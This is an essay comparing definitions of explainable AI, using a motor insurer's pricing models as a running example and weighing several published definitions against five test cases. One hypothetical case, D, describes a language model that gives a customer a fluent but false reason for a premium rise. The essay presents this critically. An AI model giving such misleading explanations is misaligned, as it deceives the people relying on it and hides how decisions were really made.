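# What counts as an adequate definition of explainable AI, and what reviews of single sectors add

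## Explainable AI and the tests a definition can be put to

Explainable AI (XAI) is a name for attempts to let people understand what an AI system does and why. Some writers use the name for a field of research, others for the methods that come out of the field, and others for AI systems that give reasons along with their results. The demand for explanations comes mostly from the use of machine learning, the technique behind most current AI. In machine learning, a computer derives the system's rules from data instead of programmers writing them, and the result can be so complicated that even the people who built the system cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Employers, parole authorities and lenders still use such systems, and a person who is refused a loan will usually want to know why.

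Explainable AI has no agreed definition. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the field has no broadly accepted meanings for "explanation", "explainability", "interpretability" or "transparency", and that his own usage may contradict other people's. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, traces the disagreement to four questions: what needs explaining, to whom, by what means, and to what end. For example, a developer looking for a bug and a customer disputing a bill may both ask for an explanation but want different things.

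The definition of explainable AI matters in practice. A regulator who requires explainable AI has to be able to tell which firms comply, and a researcher who reports that explanations made people trust a system needs some idea of what counted as an explanation.

### A motor insurer's model

A motor insurer has to quote a price to each new customer. It uses records of past policies and the claims made on them to estimate what that customer is likely to cost. A model is the rule that turns facts about a customer into a number, here the yearly premium. Those facts are called input features, and here they are the driver's age, the postcode, the car's engine power and the yearly mileage. Training is the process of finding the rule that best fits the past claims.

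Some models are short enough to write down. For example, a car insurance premium might be £250, plus £2 for each unit of horsepower, plus £200 if the driver is under 25. Anyone with the formula can check a quote by hand. A neural network, by contrast, passes the features through many layers of multiplication by learned numbers, called weights, and a single prediction may take millions of multiplications. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook, Molnar sees no chance that a human could follow the whole path from input to prediction.

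Mittelstadt distinguishes two reasons people might call such a model a black box. The observer may have no access to the model's workings, or may have access but find them too complex to understand. The insurer's simple formula is a black box to customers only until the insurer publishes it. The neural network is a black box even to the insurer's own actuaries, who can read every weight and still not understand how it works, so publishing the weights would not solve the problem.

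It helps to keep "transparency" for how open a model's workings are to inspection, whether or not anybody understands them. Mittelstadt instead uses the word for information about how people design, test and govern a system. "Explainability" is the broader term, meaning the property of a system that lets some audience come to understand some aspect of it. Some authors use "interpretability" as a synonym for explainability, while others use it more narrowly for how far a person can understand the model itself.

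### How the methods divide

Textbooks and surveys sort explainable AI methods by three distinctions, which have hardly changed in recent years. *Transparent AI* (2025) and *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) both list them.

An explanation can be intrinsic or post hoc. The insurer may use only models simple enough to read, such as the formula above. These models are intrinsically interpretable. Or it may train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to find out what the model is doing, which is post hoc explanation.

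Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a customer's £800 premium. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, such as how much postcode matters across all the insurer's customers.

The remaining distinction is between model-specific and model-agnostic methods. Model-specific methods rely on the model's internal workings and apply to only one type of model. Model-agnostic methods use only the model's predictions on altered inputs. In permutation feature importance, for example, the insurer takes a sample of customers, randomly shuffles their postcodes among them, runs the model again and measures how much worse the new predictions fit the actual claims. If the error hardly grows, the model made little use of postcode. Molnar describes the general procedure as sampling data, intervening on it, collecting predictions and aggregating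 the results.

The post hoc explanation that comes up most often in arguments about definitions is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for one output. A widely used version relies on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For the simple formula the calculation is short. If the customer's car has 150 horsepower and the average car has 110, the share due to engine power is

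£2 × 150 − £2 × 110 = £80.

Engine power makes this customer's premium £80 higher than it would be with an average engine. A neural network has no single figure like £2 per horsepower to read off, so the method has to estimate each feature's share from the model's outputs for many altered inputs. This makes attribution methods, in Molnar's description, a kind of model on top of the model, and he considers them less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions. He is more comfortable with methods that report the model's raw predictions, such as counterfactual explanations ("with a 90-horsepower car your premium would be £120 lower"). His concern is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does.

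Each of these distinctions has unclear cases. The £80 above can be calculated from an intrinsically interpretable model using only the coefficient and two engine sizes, but it is also a Shapley value, which textbooks classify as post hoc and model-agnostic. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an older edition of Molnar's book, notes that permutation importance, a post hoc method, also works on decision trees, although a short tree can be understood without it. The 2025 survey of clinical systems counts attention weights, numbers inside a transformer network that govern how much each part of the input influences the others, as an intrinsically interpretable component, which many researchers would dispute. Speith (2022) reviewed the competing classifications in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* and concluded that any one of them may not be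 enough to chart the field. A definition that depends on the distinction between intrinsic and post hoc will be vague in the same cases as the distinction itself.

### Where the name came from

The term "explainable AI" is newer than the problem it names. It goes back to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), which describes a US Army training game called Full Spectrum Command. The player led a company of about 120 soldiers, and software moved the soldiers. An order to a platoon passed through several layers of sub-tasks before any soldier moved, so players could come to feel that their orders made no difference, or blame the software for their own mistakes. A feature called "Explainable AI" addressed this. In the replay after a mission, the player clicked on a soldier and picked one of five questions about the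 platoon, such as what its mission was or how much ammunition it had left. The system answered by filling in a ready-made English sentence from its log.

Van Lent and colleagues pointed to an earlier example of the idea: Mycin, a 1970s program that diagnosed infections with hand-written rules. It could list the rules it had used, because doctors would not accept a diagnosis without reasons.

They also acknowledged their feature's limits. The software contained the rule that soldiers secure the perimeter before they assault a building, but not the reason for it, so it could not answer a player who asked why. An Army evaluation in 2003 covered the game but not the explanations, so there was no evidence yet that they helped anyone. The developers also removed the answers about squads and smaller teams, partly to keep players' attention on platoons and partly because the answers accurately revealed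 behaviour that did not match Army doctrine.

The term became common in the second half of the 2010s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used it to name a funding programme for models that people could understand without a great loss of performance. The soldiers in the game had followed task knowledge written by programmers, whereas the DARPA programme dealt with models that had learned their own rules. Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis (2023), in *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain*, found in their literature searches that 2022 alone had produced nearly as many papers as all earlier years together. The term has been applied to a military game, rule-based medical programs and neural networks, so it is not surprising that it has no single meaning.

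### Three things a definition may be doing

To judge a definition of XAI, readers need to know what its author was trying to do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) illustrates how standards differ with the definer's purpose. A boundary commission wants precision, a court wants fairness, and a lexicographer wants accuracy.

A definition may report how people already use a word, as dictionary definitions do. Such a definition is faulty if it fits usage poorly. People use the term XAI in different senses, so an accurate report of its usage has to list them.

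A definition may instead stipulate a meaning, whether or not others use the term that way. Prentzas and colleagues do this openly when they define XAI "for the purpose of this survey". Nobody can refute a stipulation, though it may turn out to be useless. It does harm if other authors later cite it as a report of what the term means.

Explication, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called it, lies between these. It replaces a vague concept with a sharper one that can serve the same purposes. Carnap's stock example is the concept of fish. The everyday concept, which works well for a fishmonger, used to include whales. Biologists replaced it with one that covers, roughly, cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates, and so excludes whales. They accept this departure from ordinary speech because the new concept lets them make more true generalizations.

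The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four requirements for a good explication:

- Similarity: the new concept must be usable in place of the old one in the contexts that matter, though considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness: it must be more precise than the old concept.
- Fruitfulness: it should help people to state general laws, or connect the subject with theories that already work.
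- Simplicity: if several candidates do equally well on the other points, the simplest wins.

All four are matters of degree. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, adds that an explication is adequate if it meets them well enough for the theory it is meant to serve, and that a vague concept can have several adequate replacements and no single correct one. (Brun would not call an explication a definition at all, although it often includes one. The encyclopedia does, and so do most people who write about XAI.)

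Carnap used the method to separate two senses in which scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. In the first, the hypothesis's probability given the evidence is above some fixed threshold, so the hypothesis is now likely. In the second, the evidence makes the hypothesis more likely than it was before. For example, if learning that a driver has a sports car raises the probability that he will make a claim this year from 10% to 15%, the evidence confirms that hypothesis in the second sense but, with a threshold of 50%, not in the first. People who mixed the two senses could derive the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. "Explainable" may well also have two or three reasonable meanings that cause trouble only when someone treats them as one.

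The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing is lost when explication removes them. Strawson's objection has some force for XAI. Defining an explainable model as one with fewer than twenty parameters, for example, would be easy and exact, but a firm could comply with that definition while its customers understood nothing. The similarity requirement is meant to rule out such definitions.

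### Four working tests

Carnap's requirements are too general to apply directly to a sentence in a journal article or a regulation, but they suggest more practical tests when supplemented by the ordinary logic of definitions.

Philosophers use counterexamples to test whether a definition is too broad or too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. Intensional adequacy is a lot to ask of a definition of explainable AI. A counterexample also doesn't always refute an explication, which may reclassify some cases, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. But whoever proposes the definition should then explain what the reclassification gains.

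A definition can also be circular. "Explainable AI is AI that can explain its decisions" is uninformative because it defines "explainable" using the verb "explain". More often the circularity is less obvious because the definition relies on the word "explanation", which the author leaves undefined. Mittelstadt observes that researchers in the field often call a simplified approximation of a complex model an explanation, whereas in the philosophy of science the word usually means a statement of causes. Two readers can therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about which systems meet it.

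A definition should also allow somebody to check whether it applies. Brun mentions the mineralogist's concept of hardness, which rests on which mineral scratches which, so anyone can settle a dispute about two stones by trying to scratch one with the other. Some definitions of interpretability come close to this. One calls a model interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict its outputs, which the insurer could test by giving an actuary fifty customer files and counting the correct predictions. The insurer can't test whether a model is "understandable to humans" until someone specifies which humans and what they should be able to do.

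The most useful test is whether the definition confuses what explainability is with what people hope to get from it. Mittelstadt lists many of these hopes, including accountability, legal compliance, the repair of faulty models, the detection of bias, and users' trust. If a system is defined as explainable only if its users come to trust it, then "explanations produce trust" is true by definition, and no experiment can test it. Worse, a system could qualify by reassuring users with a false explanation, but not if it lost their trust by accurately revealing a bad model. Prentzas and colleagues avoid this problem by naming trust as an aim of XAI and leaving it out of their definition.

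Including a goal in a definition is not necessarily a mistake, since we define many things by their purpose. A painkiller, for example, is a drug that relieves pain. Understanding, at least, seems to belong in the definition of explainable AI, because an explanation that could not help anyone understand anything would hardly be an explanation. We can test each further goal by asking whether a system could reach it without being explainable, or be explainable without reaching it. Trust seems weak on both counts, as the example of Full Spectrum Command suggests, while accountability is harder to judge.

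### Five cases

Carnap advised making the old concept "as clear as possible by informal explanations and examples" before replacing it (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). Brun recommends describing cases where the concept clearly applies and cases where it clearly does not. The five cases below all involve the motor insurer, and some are deliberately hard.

| Case | What the insurer has | Open to inspection? | Faithful account? | Can a customer follow it? |
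|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A short decision tree | Yes | Yes, the tree itself | Yes |
| B | A complex model with feature attributions | Not necessarily | Approximately | Usually |
| C | A large neural network with published code and weights | Yes | None offered | No |
| D | A language model that gives a fluent but false reason | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| E | An accurate account of a network's internals | Not necessarily | Yes | No, only specialists can |

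The tree in case A has three questions: whether the driver is under 25, whether the postcode is in a high-claims area, and whether the driver made a claim in the last three years. Each path ends in a price. Molnar would allow the phrase "entirely interpretable" only for the simplest models, such as very short trees, "if at all". A definition that excludes this tree is almost certainly too narrow. Some definitions may exclude it because they require the system to produce an explanation, and the tree produces only a price. The tree shares the weakness of the soldiers in the Army game, since a customer can see that drivers under 25 pay more without learning why they should.

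Case B is typical of what XAI researchers now produce. The customer gets a quote of £800 with a note: average premium £600, plus £140 for age, plus £90 for postcode, minus £30 for low mileage. The note is easy to read but may describe only roughly what the model did. A definition that excludes it departs far from current usage, while one that includes it without requiring faithfulness to the model makes it hard to exclude case D. People can reasonably disagree about B, so the test is whether a definition gives an answer at all, and on what grounds.

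In case C the insurer is as open as it can be, and anyone can download the network and rerun their own quote. The network is still complex, so most people would say the customer has had no explanation. The case tests definitions based on transparency. Openness still has some value to outsiders, because a researcher with access to the weights can apply model-specific methods that secrecy would have ruled out.

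In case D, the insurer lets a language model, a system trained to produce text, set the price and answer questions about it. A customer asks why the premium rose and is told that high mileage was the reason. In fact, lower mileage would not have changed the price, but a different postcode would have reduced it. The answer is clear and polite but false, and the customer is satisfied with it. Mittelstadt counts the exploitation of users' trust through false explanations among the risks of explainable AI. Such an answer is a poor reason to call the system explainable, because it leaves the customer with a false belief about the system, even though ordinary English allows a false explanation to be called an explanation.

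Case E reverses this. A team of specialists traces how the network combines postcode and age, writes it up correctly in forty pages, and confirms the account by experiment. An auditor with the right training now understands the model, but the customer does not and never will. Under a definition that names no audience, the system is either explainable or not, and either answer is wrong for somebody. A definition that names an audience allows both answers, but it makes explainability a relation between a system and a group of people, so a firm could no longer simply announce that its model is explainable.

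## General definitions compared part by part

A general definition of explainable AI has to hold in every field of use, and many have been proposed. In *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, Emamirad, Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues (2023) complain that every review paper offers its own definition, and they also propose one.

The definitions are easier to compare in parts. Buchholz's questions about what needs explaining, to whom and to what end supply three of them: the object, the audience and the purpose. Three more are useful. The bearer is the kind of thing that the author calls explainable, which may be a research field, a method, a system or an output. Definitions also differ in the effect that an explanation must have on the audience's understanding, and in whether the explanation has to be faithful. These seven definitions cover most of the range:

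- David Gunning of DARPA wrote that XAI would create machine-learning techniques with which human users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, as Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues quote him in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019).
- In the definition by Biran and Cotton (2017), explainability is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", according to Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*.
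- For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues themselves, an explainable AI is one that, given an audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".
- Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, hold that explainability provides insights to a targeted audience to fulfil a need.
- Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, call a system S explainable in an aspect X, to an addressee A and in a context C, if and only if some explainer E enables A to understand X in C by giving A a body of information I.
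- Emamirad and colleagues define XAI, for a given application domain, as a system of elements and methods which ensures that the relevant users understand and trust AI agents and their outputs.
- Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, call a system explainable if it has a means of producing explanations, for a target group and with some goal, of a matter in itself or in another system. An explanation, in their final wording, is provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of the group to understand that matter.

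| Definition | Bearer | Object | Audience | Effect on understanding | Purpose | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunning (DARPA) | A set of techniques | AI systems | Human users | Users understand | Appropriate trust, effective management | Hinted at by "appropriately" |
| Biran and Cotton | A system, by implication | The cause of a decision | An observer | A matter of degree | None | Implied by "cause" |
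| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | An AI system | Its functioning | Any given audience | Clear or easy to understand | None stated | Not stated |
| Saeed and Omlin | Techniques | Not stated | A targeted audience | None | A need | Not stated |
| Chazette and colleagues | A system | One aspect of it | An addressee in a context | Addressee understands | None | Implied by "understand" |
| Emamirad and colleagues | A system of methods | AI agents and outputs | Relevant users | Users understand | Trust | Not stated |
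| Leue and colleagues | The explaining system | A matter in that system or another | A target group | A measurable contribution | A goal, left open | Required, with proof |

The wording attributed to Biran and Cotton is uncertain because later authors report it differently. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022), in its terminology tables, attributes the sentence about degrees to Tim Miller, who adopted it. The tables credit Biran and Cotton with a definition of "interpretable" instead: a system is interpretable if a human can understand its operations, either by inspecting them or through an explanation. Emamirad and colleagues credit Biran and Cotton's paper with defining XAI as a system's ability to explain its decisions and make the process transparent.

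### What carries the property

Gunning was describing what a funding programme would build, so his sentence is closer to a promise than a definition. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use "XAI" for the area of research on explaining an AI system's decisions. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) defines explainability as a property of information, namely its potential "to be used for explaining".

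"Explainable AI" can name both a research field and a kind of system, just as "medicine" names both a profession and the drugs it prescribes. But using the field's methods doesn't necessarily make a system explainable. A motor insurer that adds feature attributions to its model has used XAI methods, but its system may still not be explainable. A regulator needs a definition that applies to systems, because it has to decide whether a particular system complies with a rule.

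Authors who apply the word "explainable" to systems disagree over who does the explaining. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, the AI produces the details or reasons. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) allows the explainer to be another system, a human expert or an engineer's manual, and treats a system that explains itself as a special case. Leue and colleagues give the example of Bob, who tries several times to get a coffee from a smart coffee machine and gives up. An app on his phone later tells him that the machine was still being cleaned, so the explanation comes from the app, at a different time and place from the event.

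The short decision tree in case A outputs only a price, so it is not explainable AI on a literal reading of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition. They almost certainly don't intend this, because they count models that are transparent by themselves as part of explainable AI. Under the relational definition of Chazette and colleagues, the tree is explainable if an employee shows it to the customer.

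### What gets explained, and to whom

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues started from the Cambridge Dictionary's entry for "explanation", where an explanation is the details or reasons that make something clear, and replaced the person who gives them with a model. They noticed two ambiguities, since both the suitability of the details or reasons and the clarity of the result depend on who receives them, so they added the audience to the definition. This step is sound, and it deals with case E, the accurate account that only specialists can follow.

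A definition that names the audience still leaves open what that audience should understand. Bohlender and Köhl imagine a satnav that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a traffic message about an accident. The message log would explain the detour to an engineer, but the average driver would not understand it and needs a symbol on the map. If the driver instead wants to know how to make the satnav stay on the motorway, the symbol does not help, but the manual may.

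This way of defining explainability comes from requirements engineering, the part of software development that works out what a system must be like. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, treated explainability as a quality to specify in advance, like security or speed. Chazette and colleagues built on that definition. They reviewed 229 papers (104 from a manual search and 125 from following citations), then debated the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists who had each submitted a notion of explainability beforehand.

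The papers disagreed about nearly every variable. They called for explanations of a system's reasoning, parameters, intentions, behaviour in the world, decision criteria, predictive accuracy or knowledge about the user. Context also matters, because a person under time pressure may fail to understand something they could follow at leisure. Chazette and colleagues concluded that several complementary definitions of explainability exist, and wrote theirs in an abstract form that each project can adjust.

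On this view, "is the insurer's model explainable?" has no answer until it is narrowed to a question such as "can customers understand, from the letter they receive, which facts about them raised their premium?" The drawback is that an insurer free to choose its own X can choose an easy one. Predictive accuracy is on the list, so a leaflet stating that the model's estimates are wrong by £40 on average would make the model explainable in that respect. A rule that uses the definition has to specify X, A and C. Bohlender and Köhl accept this and offer a framework that each application domain must make concrete. They expect that "explainable" on its own may one day refer to a known standard within a domain.

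The audience is also open to interpretation. "Average drivers" include people who cannot read a map, and their failure to understand should not disqualify every map. Bohlender and Köhl therefore refer to a representative member, who has the group's typical knowledge and abilities. Someone still has to decide who is representative, and an insurer might choose a fairly well-informed customer.

### How much understanding

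Most of the definitions refer to understanding but differ in how much of it they require. For Köhl and colleagues, an explanation must make any representative of the group understand the matter. For Leue and colleagues, it only has to contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges and no single piece of information is enough. This reflects how people talk, but it is an easy requirement to meet. Telling a customer that postcode is one of the model's inputs would meet it, because that adds a little to their understanding of an £800 quote. Biran and Cotton avoid setting a threshold by making explainability a matter of degree. This suits a researcher who is comparing two methods, but a regulator would have to set a threshold.

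One objection is that all such definitions only move the obscurity from "explanation" to "understanding". Bohlender and Köhl agree that the obscurity moves, but reply that understanding is more tangible than explanation because psychologists already study it. Chazette and colleagues suggest measuring understanding with questionnaires and usability tests. Sokol and Flach suggest that a machine could test it by questioning the person who received the explanation.

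These tests of understanding can mislead. Bohlender and Köhl point out that an engineer who receives a ready-made fix for a bug can repair it without understanding it. Asking people whether they have understood is worse, because they tend to overestimate their understanding, a bias that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *In Terms of Explainability* uses a lenient test, under which a person understands a matter if they have at least one of a family of abilities, ranging from recognising content to designing it.

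Saeed and Omlin assign understanding entirely to interpretability rather than explainability, and define interpretability as how far the insights make sense given the audience's domain knowledge. Read literally, their definitions would allow a system to be explainable to people who could make no sense of its explanations, provided that these met some need. They admit that their distinction "is not ideal".

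### Trust and other purposes

The most important word in Gunning's sentence is "appropriately". Trust is appropriate, or warranted, when users rely on a system to the extent that it is reliable. Summaries of DARPA's aims tend to omit this qualifier. In Sokol and Flach, the aim is for humans to "understand, trust and effectively manage" the systems. Saeed and Omlin also refer simply to trust, and Schwalbe and Finzel describe XAI as increasing trust in learned models. By these summaries, a technique that made customers trust a bad pricing model would succeed, even though it would fail by Gunning's wording.

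Barredo Arrieta and colleagues have a different complaint about Gunning's definition, that it leaves out further purposes such as fairness, causality and informativeness. A definition is better without these purposes, because each one adds a condition that a system could fail even when its explanations are good. Their own final definition is better for this reason, since it states none of them.

The definition by Emamirad and colleagues makes trust a condition of success, so an accurate explanation counts as a failure if it leads users to lose trust in a bad model.

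Wahler and Neubert (2023), in *A scientific definition of explainable artificial intelligence for decision making*, used a literature review and a semantic analysis to derive a definition that begins by saying explainable AI in decision making "seeks" to increase trust and reliability. Because "seeks" is weaker than "ensures", a system can fit this part of the definition without increasing trust, and an experiment could still find that explanations fail to produce trust. But the aim does little to distinguish explainable AI from other things, since insurers also seek trust by offering money-back guarantees and reliability by cleaning their data.

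Chazette and colleagues leave trust out of their definition, so they can investigate how explainability affects it. They list 57 system qualities that explainability may affect, including stakeholders' trust, for which the literature reported both positive and negative effects. The list also includes transparency, as a result of giving explanations, and understandability, for which the reported effects were again mixed. The negative effects on understandability are odd because, by their definition, a system is explainable only if the addressee comes to understand the aspect in question. Any harm to understanding must therefore concern other aspects or other people.

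Leue and colleagues include a variable goal, θ, which could be trust, customer satisfaction or something else. Their wording does not require the explanation to achieve θ. This keeps trust from accidentally becoming a condition, but it also means that θ never determines whether a system counts as explainable AI.

### Faithfulness

Bohlender and Köhl separate information from the representation that carries it. Information in their sense is always true, but a representation can misrepresent. A street map carries information about the roads because it would look different if the roads ran differently. Similarly, a faithful explanation carries the relevant information about the system, which even a convincing made-up story does not.

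Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are less consistent. In their list of terms, they associate explainability with an interface that is both "an accurate proxy of the decision maker" and comprehensible to humans, but the definition they later state omits accuracy.

Leue and colleagues, by contrast, began with a definition that did not mention correctness and added "provably correct" after working through two invented traffic scenarios. In one, an ambulance driver asks a traffic-management system how to get through a crowded junction quickly and safely. Nobody would want a false answer there, which supports the view that explanations ought to be correct, but not the view that incorrect ones aren't explanations. Leue and colleagues concede that correctness isn't strictly necessary. Their definition is best read as an explication in Carnap's sense, one that departs from ordinary usage to give auditors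 something they could certify.

The drawback of Leue and colleagues' definition is that it generally excludes case B, the complex model with feature attributions. They require that an explanation follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, though they admit that complete correctness is a problem for models of context. The designer of a coffee machine may have a specification to reason from, but an insurer with a neural network has the weights and no specification of what the network has learned. The £80 share for engine power in the simple pricing formula would pass because it follows by arithmetic, but an estimated share for a neural network generally would not. The word "provably" therefore excludes much of what XAI researchers now produce. Requiring accuracy to a stated degree instead would still exclude the false reason in case D.

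### Explainability and interpretability

Graziani and colleagues name six works that equate "interpretable" with "explainable" and eight that distinguish them. This count is doubtful because their introduction cites a well-known paper by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton as using the words interchangeably, while their review lists the same paper among those that distinguish them. Sokol and Flach found circular definitions, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it".

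Authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability do so in different ways. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability as passive, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as active, covering whatever the model does to clarify its workings. Saeed and Omlin treat interpretability as a property of the explanation, not the model. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) treats explainability as the most demanding notion, since the user has to see how the model's parameters contribute to a decision and what they represent.

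Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, calls a model interpretable if its builders have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. She uses "explanation" for post hoc accounts of black boxes. In their summary, Graziani and colleagues describe these accounts as "possibly unreliable and misleading".

The customer's note in case B (plus £140 for age, plus £90 for postcode) therefore gets a different label under each definition. Rudin would call it an explanation of a model that is not interpretable. The note itself may be highly interpretable under Saeed and Omlin's definition, because customers can read it. It does not meet the standard for explainability in *The Need for Standardized Explainability*, because it contains nothing about the parameters.

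Most of these differences are choices of label, and they do no harm if writers state which label they are using. Along with her distinction, Rudin claims that post hoc explanations are often unfaithful and advises using interpretable models instead. Readers can accept or reject the claim and the advice whichever labels they use.

### Is transparency necessary or sufficient?

"Transparency" has a similar problem. Lipton defined it as a human's ability to comprehend the mechanism of a model. Sokol and Flach describe his three senses of the word, which the insurer's models can illustrate:

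- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole model. Anyone with a calculator can do this with the formula that adds £2 per horsepower to a base price.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step of the computation makes sense on its own. A formula with 400 such terms could be decomposable, although nobody could keep the whole of it in mind.
- Algorithmic transparency: a person understands the procedure that produced the model. A statistician who fits the formula by least squares knows that the result has the smallest total squared error on the past claims, even before seeing it.

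Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, and Schwalbe and Finzel require that a human understand how it works. Transparency in these senses is enough for some understanding by definition. If "transparency" means openness to inspection, it is not enough, because in case C the insurer has published everything and the customer understands nothing.

Sokol and Flach try to identify what openness lacks. They summarise their view in an equation:

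Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The equation means that people understand a system by reasoning about what they can see of it, using what they already know. There is nothing to calculate, although the vertical bar looks like the one in conditional probability. A drawing of a short decision tree is explainable to someone who knows how to follow the branches and what the features mean. As the tree grows, it stays just as open, but fewer people can reason about it. An algorithm can then do part of the reasoning. For example, it might search a huge pricing tree for a neighbouring branch that ends in a different price, and report that the customer would have paid £150 less without last year's claim.

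Even a short tree can mislead people. Sokol and Flach cite a 2022 study by Bell and others in which the drawing of a tree led people without technical expertise to believe that the feature at the top was the most important. They also deny that simulating a model is the same as understanding it. A clerk can follow the insurer's tree to the right price without knowing why drivers under 25 pay more. The relational definition fits this case well, since the clerk understands one aspect (how this customer came to pay this price) but not another (why the insurer has this rule).

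*The Need for Standardized Explainability* requires transparency, in that the user has to see what the parameters do. But the insurer could keep every weight secret and still truthfully tell a customer that a 90-horsepower car would cut the premium by £120, because it can find this out from the model's predictions alone. Sokol and Flach also include transparency in their equation, but in their account it may be a property of an insight into a black box, without the model itself being transparent.

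Checking an explanation does not always require openness either. In case D, the language model's explanation is that high mileage raised the premium. This is wrong, and anyone who can request a second quote with a lower mileage can find the error. The claims in case E are about the inside of the network, so an outsider would need the weights to check them. Openness is therefore necessary for explaining and checking some aspects of a system, but it should not be a condition of explainability in general.

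### Where the definitions disagree

The table below applies the seven definitions to the five cases, with the customer as the audience. "Unclear" means the wording supports either answer.

| Definition | A: short tree | B: attributions | C: published network | D: false reason | E: specialist account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunning (DARPA) | Yes | If trust is warranted | No | No | No |
| Biran and Cotton | Yes | Partly | Hardly | No | Hardly |
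| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Saeed and Omlin | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chazette and colleagues | Yes | For some aspects | Depends on the explainer | Unclear | No |
| Emamirad and colleagues | If trusted | If trusted | No | Unclear | No |
| Leue and colleagues | Yes, once shown | Usually not | No | No | No |

The published network in case C is not explainable to customers as it stands under any of the seven definitions. It could become so under the relational definition. If a university group used the weights to produce a summary that customers could understand, the network would be explainable to them in the aspect summarized, even though the insurer had explained nothing. Bohlender and Köhl add that somebody must actually be able to produce the explanation, and that its theoretical existence is not enough. The university's work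 would not count under the wording of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, because the AI itself has to produce the details or reasons. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* defines explainability as the potential of information for use in explaining, so by that definition the weights may have some explainability from the day the insurer publishes them.

The definitions differ more on Case D. Leue and colleagues exclude the false reason outright. Biran and Cotton's wording excludes it because the customer has the wrong idea of what caused the price. (Sokol and Flach would reserve the word "cause" for insights from causal models, but here it means only that changing the postcode changes the price.) Gunning's wording excludes it because the customer's trust is not appropriate.

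Whether the definition by Chazette and colleagues rules out false explanations depends on whether a person can understand something through a falsehood. In ordinary English, nobody can understand that mileage raised the price if it did not, yet people do speak of understanding a theory that is wrong. Bohlender and Köhl explicitly close this gap by distinguishing real understanding from the feeling of it, and later versions of the definition would be safer if they did the same.

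The remaining three definitions are the most likely to accept a false explanation. The language model's reason makes its functioning seem clear, which may be all that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require. Under Saeed and Omlin's definition, the answer meets the customer's need for one, unless "insights" have to be true. Saeed and Omlin do ask whether explanations are reasonable for the model's decision, but only as a question about interpretability. The definition by Emamirad and colleagues has the worst result. If "understood" can mean "thought they understood", the false answer satisfies it, but a true answer that made the customer lose trust in the insurer would not.

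### What conceptual analysis can settle

All the arguments above could be made by conceptual analysis alone. It can show that a definition is circular, that its wording admits a false explanation, or that two authors who seem to disagree are using one word for two things. It can also show that trust and understanding are separate, since that takes only a single coherent example of one without the other.

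Experiments, rather than analysis, are needed to find out how often they differ in practice, whether customers who read a feature attribution understand their premium any better, and how accurate an insurer's attributions are.

The meaning of "explainable" also cannot fill in the variables of the relational definition. A driver who has been refused cover may be owed an account of how the model works, or only a statement of what would have changed the outcome, depending on what insurers owe to the people they turn away. The demand for provable correctness raises a more technical difficulty, because proving that an explanation is correct first requires an exact statement of what it would mean for an explanation and a model to agree.

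## Formal definitions and what they can check

Nobody can prove an explanation wrong unless it contains a definite claim. Suppose the motor insurer tells a customer that her age was "important" for her £800 quote. This could mean that she would pay less if she were older, that the model would predict badly without age, or that young drivers make more claims. She can't test the explanation until the insurer says which it means. Some researchers therefore want definitions exact enough to let people show that an explanation is false.

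In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues find this vagueness in some of the best-known methods. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the input and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. LIME's inventors did not define which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important.

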